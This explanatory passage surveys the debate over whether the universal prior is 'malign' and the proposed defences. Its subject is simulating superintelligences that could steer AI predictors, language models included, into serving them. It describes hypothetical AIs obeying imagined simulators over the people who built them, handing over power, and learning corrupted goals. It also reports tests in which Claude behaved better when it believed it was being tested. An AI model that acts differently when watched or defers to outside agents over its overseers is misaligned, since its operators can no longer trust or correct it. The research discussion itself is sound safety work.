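In 2024 another critic objected that the consequentialists could not predict their victims. The universal prior is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work out its exact values. The consequentialists live inside a program, so they can't simulate somebody who is using the prior. They can only simulate somebody using a practical substitute, which would favour fast programs. The consequentialists' own program is extremely slow because it simulates an entire universe. They would therefore have influence over the universal prior but not over the practical substitutes, whose users are the only ones they can predict.

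The consequentialists face a further difficulty if the victim's prior includes the consequentialists' program. To simulate the victim in full, they would have to simulate a universe containing a simulation of themselves, and each layer would run more slowly than the one outside it. By the time their simulation reached the moment when the victim reads their output, that moment would be far in their past.

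In the discussion that followed, a defender of the argument replied that the agents could use approximate reasoning instead of a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can work out how to win its trust without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. Chess programs likewise choose good moves by looking ahead, even when they model the later moves very crudely.

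The critic was not persuaded by the comparison. If the consequentialists approximate a victim who is approximating them, the errors might grow with each layer until the result is useless. The defender agreed that this was the crux and thought, without much confidence, that the errors would stay small. The objection doesn't refute Christiano's argument, but it identifies a step that his supporters usually take for granted. When they describe consequentialists "searching" for people who use the universal prior, they need to explain what those people are actually using.

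### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical of Christiano's argument, partly reversed his position in April 2025. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the universe where someone relies on the prior Predictoria, and the universe of the would-be manipulators Adversaria. He quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who supposed for simplicity that both have the same laws of physics and differ only in their starting conditions. If K stands for the length of the shortest description of something, given whatever has already been described, the honest program has length

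K(physics) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions) + K(where to find Predictoria's planet)

and the malign program has length

K(physics) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions) + K(where to find the simulation)

The second sum doesn't include the simulation technology, because Adversaria's inhabitants develop it as their universe runs, so the two lengths could be about equal. Wei Dai added that Adversaria might run a trillion simulations, each with about as much weight as the real Predictoria, so together they would far outweigh it.

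Under the universal prior, running a trillion simulations doesn't give them a trillion times the weight of one. A program has to specify a particular simulation, and picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the factor of a trillion. Wyeth made a similar point to a commenter. Extra copies add weight only if they make it easier for a short instruction to pick out one of them.

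Wyeth originally rejected the argument because Adversaria's program also has to specify the right planet. He also thought that if the universal prior gives simulators significant weight, then people should too, and there is no attack. He changed his mind after discussions at a conference, where Sam Eisenstat explained the argument slightly differently. Solomonoff induction, which is prediction using the universal prior, does not favor hypotheses in which the observations reach a machine that is making predictions. Under its assumptions, they could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The honest program must therefore use bits to specify a sensor attached to a robot on an inhabited planet. Adversaria's program can leave out most of that information, because Adversaria's inhabitants are interested only in decision-makers.

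People would not make this mistake, because they already know that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it. Wyeth compares the mistake to being surprised that one is a conscious mind rather than a rock, and concluding that a creator wanted minds to exist. He now thinks that Solomonoff induction would take such an argument more seriously than it deserves.

Even so, Wyeth lists many conditions that Adversaria would have to meet. Its physics must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without the program having to specify it. This probably has to happen fairly early, because a very late moment may take a long description to locate. (Christiano's answer to a similar worry was that the honest program also has to start reading late, when the camera exists.) The inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care very much about influencing other mathematically possible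 universes, though Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rivals. Predictoria must be computable and able to reason about Adversaria.

Adversaria also loses weight over time. A complete malign hypothesis must specify when the interference will happen, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. Fewer than 1,024 moments, for example, can have descriptions shorter than 10 bits. As more of the moments with short descriptions pass without interference, Predictoria's users should become more confident that they are not in that kind of simulation. Wei Dai had suggested that Adversaria could keep its weight by ending simulations after it interferes and starting new ones from an untouched state. Wyeth thinks the limit on short descriptions eventually outweighs this effect, but only slowly, so fear of Adversaria could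 still affect decisions for many years, especially important ones.

His guess is that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". Any machine that people could build would use an approximation, and the argument might not apply to it. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) treats Solomonoff's theory as an attempt to build a universal predictor that meets two requirements about computability. He shows that the attempt fails, using a generalised version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam argued that for any computable method of prediction, somebody can construct a computable sequence that always does what the method considers less likely. Sterkenburg also criticises the idea that the theory is an ideal for machine learning to approach. If it isn't, a proof that the universal prior is malign would not by itself show that a practical learning system has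 the same fault.

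## Which designs are exposed, and the proposed defences

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that practical systems could well share the fault. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that the universal prior is not essential to the danger. A system is exposed if it has

- a bias towards simple explanations, which Kosoy thinks any powerful agent needs;
- cartesian hypotheses, like those of AIXI;
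- enough reasoning power to estimate which civilisations exist in possible universes and what they would simulate, a study that Kosoy calls metacosmology.

In the story that accompanies the review, seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being, the Holy One, to save their world from monsters. The Holy One wants to help whoever summoned it, and the problem soon looks easy. But it keeps wondering why it is the Holy One, and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. The physics of the wizards' world doesn't explain this, but metacosmology does, because many simple universes contain civilisations with a motive to simulate the Holy One's point of view. The Holy One concludes that these simulators are its true summoners and starts fulfilling their wishes.

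Each of the Holy One's hypotheses needs a bridge rule, which specifies where in the world the Holy One's observations come from. As in Christiano's argument, the simulators can make a short rule sufficient, so the simulation hypothesis has the advantage even though it explains the laws of physics no better. In Kosoy's alternative ending, the Holy One expects the simulators to change what happens next, which matches Christiano's argument. The main ending is closer to probable environment hacking.

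### Abstract arguments and concrete motives

A commenter replied that people don't come to want things this way. Someone in the Holy One's place would learn to value helping the chief wizard, helping "my summoner" and saving the world at the same time. If these goals conflicted, the wizard standing in the room would probably matter more than an abstract idea. The commenter was confident that no metacosmological argument could motivate anyone like them to stab their own family.

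Kosoy asked the commenter to imagine being highly confident that simulators would bring the whole family back to life in heaven if the stabbing took place, and send them all to hell if it did not. People already cut each other open in surgery for the patient's good, and some do strange things because they believe in heaven and hell. The commenter could not imagine being more than 95 percent sure of any such argument. Kosoy thought this was because nobody yet knows any metacosmology. It would be much more convincing if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain.

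Nobody has such an explanation, so Kosoy's answer only shows what could persuade a reasoner. The commenter's point still matters for design, because an AI that learned to care about particular people would be harder to redirect than one that cares about whoever fills the role of programmer.

The commenter also wondered why a capable AI would accept an argument that Kosoy, on reflection, presumably would not. Kosoy replied that the argument depends on who is considering it, as with the oracle and the farmer in Matolcsi's story. Simulators have a reason to target the Holy One but little reason to target a milkmaid.

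### Speed priors and neural networks

The speed prior is a variant of the universal prior that also penalises programs by the logarithm of their running time. A program that takes 1,024 times as long as another is penalised by 10 more bits. Xu thought this might help, because consequentialists need a very long time to evolve, take control of their universe and study others.

Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, doubted that it would be enough. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), Taylor pointed out that a malign hypothesis could reason abstractly about how likely the Earth is to be under alien control, instead of running a whole universe. Such reasoning can be short and fast. A commenter objected that the hypothesis would still have to work out what the aliens had chosen to show.

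Xu reports a different objection from the researcher Evan Hubinger. The fastest way to sort images, for example, might be to search for a neural network that can do it, then use that network. Searching for an especially fast network could take more time than the network would save. A program that is fast overall may therefore contain a slower network that has time to pursue its own aims.

Whether a neural network is exposed depends largely on weight sharing, which means using the same parameters in many places. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern detector across an image. Taylor thought that a large enough convolutional network could simulate the Game of Life and so have the same problem as Solomonoff induction. Without weight sharing, every step of a computation needs its own parameters, so simulating a universe would take a very large number of them, and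 Christiano considered such networks probably benign. Current language models use the same weights at every position in a text, so his conclusion offers little reassurance about them.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use language models safely as predictors, applies the argument directly to them. It calls the process that turns events in the world into training data the model's "cameras". If a model correctly assumes that its cameras are the real ones, it should never predict what a simulated camera would show. Without that assumption, it may conclude that a simulation produced its data, and whoever runs such simulations could then influence its predictions.

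A model might think from the start that it is probably in a simulation, or an improbable prompt might make it suspicious. For example, engineers might ask it to continue a document in which a truly random number generator has produced exactly the number they needed, a coincidence that a simulation would explain. Engineers can choose less suspicious prompts, but no prompt can rule out a simulation, because anything a prompt describes could also be simulated.

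A model may never learn to consider simulations, because doing so doesn't help it predict its training data. But a model that learned a general method of searching for explanations would also find the explanation that it is in a simulation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that being confident about whether a model considers simulations would probably require interpretability tools, which let people examine a model's internal workings.

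Some theorists closely link language models to the universal prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents the models as practical versions of Solomonoff induction. *Proof idea*, an early sketch, suggests that one idealised way of training language models would be equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited computing resources. Such programs could not run a universe like ours in full, so a malign program would have to rely on the abstract reasoning that Taylor described. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether trained language models are vulnerable to either attack.

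The most closely related recent work, Habdank's *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), proposes belief in a simulation as a safeguard. It suggests giving AI systems a worldview in which the universe is a simulation whose operator sees everything and would shut it down if humanity ceased to exist. Habdank cites tests in which Anthropic's model Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real.

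This makes one step of the attack more plausible, because a model's view of whether its situation is real seems to affect what it does. But the model was judging whether it was in an ordinary test, which is very different from reasoning about distant minds. Habdank's proposal also carries a risk, because an AI that already believed it was in a simulation would only have to change its mind about who was running it.

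### Keeping the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences

Arbital's main advice is to stop the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. This applies to every AI except a "Sovereign", a fully autonomous system that acts on its own judgement. Yudkowsky knew of no task for which a more limited AI would need to consider such minds, and suggested designing the first such AI so that it "does not think about aliens, period".

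He recognised that this would be difficult. A capable AI would think about aliens when it considered the Fermi paradox, and may have practical reasons to think about them in other work. Its designers would have to remove both those reasons and the question itself. Christiano called this "pretty futile", since nobody could expect to keep a sophisticated AI away from ideas that humans had already had. He was much more optimistic about finding a straightforward way to prevent the harm itself, and attributed the difference to a broader disagreement about how such systems would be structured. Language models strengthen his objection, because they learn from internet text that includes discussions of this problem.

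The commenter who disagreed with Kosoy preferred a softer version. Designers could make the AI averse to letting arguments about simulations change its whole picture of reality, and have it ask for help whenever a task seemed to require such a change. That might not be enough for a superintelligence, but it could be for an earlier system that helps people build one. Kosoy could imagine training an AI this way but did not think it would be simple.

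*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* raises the possibility of an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. Designers would need to know enough metacosmology to recognise which hypotheses to exclude. Kosoy warns that this could be very difficult, and that the knowledge could be hazardous to people who might give in to blackmail from simulators.

### Direct checks and alarms

Arbital also advises caution about any design in which the AI's beliefs about its environment are enough to cause a catastrophe. A safer design would include a check that depends on sensory input, such as requiring a signal from a physical switch before the AI does anything irreversible. A distant superintelligence might change the AI's belief about who controls the switch, but people on Earth would still decide whether to press it.

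The check works only if those people can recognise a harmful plan in time. It also offers less protection if the AI wants the signal for its own sake, because a simulator could promise that signal as a reward.

People can also use direct feedback to correct the AI's predictions. Another reviewer of Xu's post argued that enough data should remove the malign hypotheses, because Solomonoff induction eventually predicts as well as any computable method in any computable world. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a reader described a similar guarantee for a version that considers only programs of limited length and running time. This version's total error, measured in bits, can exceed an efficient predictor's by no more than the length of that predictor's shortest program. If that program is 300 bits long and each confident mistake adds 10 bits to the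 excess, the limited version can make at most 30 such mistakes.

The guarantee does not limit when the mistakes happen. A malign program could predict accurately for years, then make its one false prediction when an irreversible decision depends on it. The reviewer also acknowledged that the guarantee for Solomonoff induction fails in worlds where its predictions affect what happens, which is the case whenever people act on them.

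Yudkowsky hoped that alarms would go off when an AI began to imagine distant superintelligences planning to manipulate it. The commenter in the discussion with Kosoy suggested a related safeguard, in which the AI notices that its motives conflict and either looks for a plan that satisfies all of them or stops to ask a human. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped for every small conflict would never do anything, while one that tolerated small conflicts might overlook the honest hypothesis. For example, if the AI ignores any hypothesis with less than a billionth of the weight of the most probable one, and the honest hypothesis is more than 30 bits longer than the malign one, the AI will ignore the honest hypothesis and carry on without asking.

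### Weighing hypotheses by what is at stake

Even an AI that is almost certain it is in a simulation may have good reason to act as if it were not. Its choices in a simulation might affect only a small amount of computing hardware, while the same choices outside could affect the whole future light cone. Suppose its credence that it is in a simulation is 0.9999, and that the stakes there are a billionth as large. Multiplying credence by stakes gives

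- 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001 for the unsimulated case;
- 0.9999 × 0.000000001, or about 0.000000001, for the simulated case.

The unsimulated case still counts about 100,000 times as much. The simulated case would count for more only if the AI's credence in it rose above roughly 0.999999999.

Matolcsi thinks that the people in his story made their worst mistake when they asked the oracle for probabilities instead of considering how good each decision would be, weighted by how much depended on it. While writing his post, he thought there was a decent chance that simulators would soon thank him with a message in the sky. By the same reasoning, he would have turned down a $100 bet on it, because money is worth little in a simulation that is about to end. He concedes that some simulations could be very large, or that simulators could offer rewards in their own universe, but he still expects decisions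 outside simulations to matter more overall.

This defence depends on what the AI wants. An AI that only wants to finish a calculation, like Nelson's rogue, could value success in a simulation as highly as success in the real world, so the stakes would not differ a billionfold.

A more serious difficulty arises if the AI is still learning its goals. Taylor considered giving more weight to predictors whose decisions influence a larger part of the universe, but somebody would have to specify which parts are important. Aliens could exploit any mistake by giving their copies control of a region that the AI wrongly considered valuable. Taylor and Christiano were pessimistic about getting this right. A commenter replied that nobody has to specify importance by hand if the AI already has the correct goals, but that the problem then becomes how it acquires them. One method is inverse reinforcement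 learning, in which an AI infers what people want from what they do. If aliens can corrupt its predictions about the people it is learning from, they can also corrupt the goals it infers.

In another discussion, a commenter illustrated this with a superintelligence called Mu. Mu convinces the AI that apparent humans are really "mumans", creatures that imitate humans but have the values Mu prefers. The AI can't protect itself by comparing the stakes, because it needs goals to measure them and Mu is influencing which goals it learns. Another participant objected that Mu can only tamper with simulated humans, so an unsimulated AI that disregarded simulations would learn the right goals, but then accepted that it is hard to define precisely which hypotheses the AI should disregard.

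The commenter on Taylor's post proposed a partial solution. Designers would first make the honest hypothesis shorter, for instance by giving the AI a short way to refer to its own source code. The AI would then learn only from periods for which the honest and malign hypotheses predict the same human behaviour. If their predictions match for the coming year but diverge later, the AI could learn what people are trying to achieve this year and help with that. It would not learn their ultimate values, so the proposal could at best be a step towards a better system.

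### Refusing to respond

An AI might also adopt a policy of never doing what simulators want. If simulators would run copies of the AI only to influence it, this policy removes their reason to run them, so the AI can consistently expect few copies. A commenter on Wyeth's post defended this view and suggested that malign priors are mainly a problem of bad decision theory.

Another commenter disagreed, because an agent needs beliefs about its situation before any decision theory can tell it what to do, and to the agent a malign hypothesis is simply a belief about how the world works. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that it is hard to make a language model refuse to give in to blackmail when it only makes predictions, and that training it to act on principle would turn it into the kind of agent its designers wanted to avoid.

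An AI that considers only the causal effects of its actions would not be protected either. If it believes that 99.9 percent of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, it has a causal reason to obey. Wyeth replied that the AI would learn from experience when the rewards failed to arrive. That may be too late if the simulators' first request is to hand over power.

### Changing the prior or the agent

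Xu suggested choosing the version of the universal prior at random, for example by making the choice depend on very precise historical data. Consequentialists would then have to simulate that history exactly to find out which version people were using. If they couldn't, they would lose the advantage of targeting versions that favour their own universe. Xu estimates this advantage at 20 to 30 bits.

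Even with randomising, consequentialists with enough computing power might manage the simulation, and groups favoured by different versions might cooperate. Consequentialists would also keep the roughly 10 bits they gain by targeting important decisions. Randomising doesn't address probable environment hacking, which depends on the number of copies.

Kosoy thinks any robust defence probably has to get rid of cartesian hypotheses. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism for this purpose. Hypotheses in this theory describe the physical world and need no bridge rules. Malign hypotheses would still exist, but Kosoy argues they would lose their "astronomical advantage" over the true one. The AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives a technical overview of the theory.

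A commenter doubted that this was enough, because malign hypotheses also benefit from concentrating on influential decisions. The commenter argued that safeguards based on confidence would still fail unless the honest hypothesis came within about 30 bits of the malign ones. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one could not. The two did not settle the matter.

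Abandoning cartesian hypotheses could also make an AI more vulnerable to the attack described on Arbital, since naturalized induction is one of Yudkowsky's three conditions for it. In Taylor's example, people give a naturalized predictor a string of observations and ask it what comes next. Aliens guess the string, build many similar predictors, and show each of them the same string followed by a manipulative message. The aliens now control most of the predictors that have seen the string, so the one on Earth expects the message. Even a reliable way of detecting simulations might not help, because the aliens could use real planets instead, which Taylor calls "zoos".

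Infra-Bayesian physicalism may avoid this problem because the agent evaluates whole policies by their consequences, without estimating which copy it is. The outcome then depends on what the agent values, so the difficulty of learning the right values remains.

An AI might also discover physicalist reasoning on its own, and Kosoy suspects that humans did something similar when they developed science. But inside a cartesian AI, the physicalist reasoner would be another hypothesis with its own aims, which could also be dangerous.

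### How much attention the problem deserves

Christiano's wish to keep his name off the problem reflected a broader dispute about priorities. In the comments on Arbital's page about modelling distant superintelligences, he argued that concerns AI researchers will dismiss as crazy need much stronger support than this one had. He warned that if people who work on AI safety keep raising poorly supported concerns, researchers will stop listening when a strange-sounding one turns out to be real.

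He also found the danger of an AI simulating a hostile mind unconvincing in itself. He argued that it would matter only if speculating about aliens were a far better route to powerful AI than ordinary research, which would mean the research was going hopelessly slowly. An AI with so much computing power would also already be thinking about how to think, so its designers would need it to judge its own weaknesses accurately whether or not it ever considered aliens.

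Yudkowsky replied that he was worried about an AI that is safe only because of its preferences. Such an AI might have enough computing power to be extremely dangerous but, by design, use only a fraction of it. If it modelled a hostile superintelligence in depth, the modelled mind would be smaller than the AI but would have no such restraint. He agreed that he would not start with this problem with people who already found it hard to take AI risk seriously.

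His reply defends the advice not to think about aliens, but it concerns a simulated mind that escapes, which probable environment hacking doesn't require.

Later writers have mostly agreed with Christiano that the problem isn't urgent. Matolcsi expects that none of this will matter in practice in the medium term, and thinks there are more ordinary reasons to distrust an oracle. Kosoy is less willing to set the problem aside, since an AI that is safe only because it can't yet work out who might be simulating it becomes less safe as it grows more capable.
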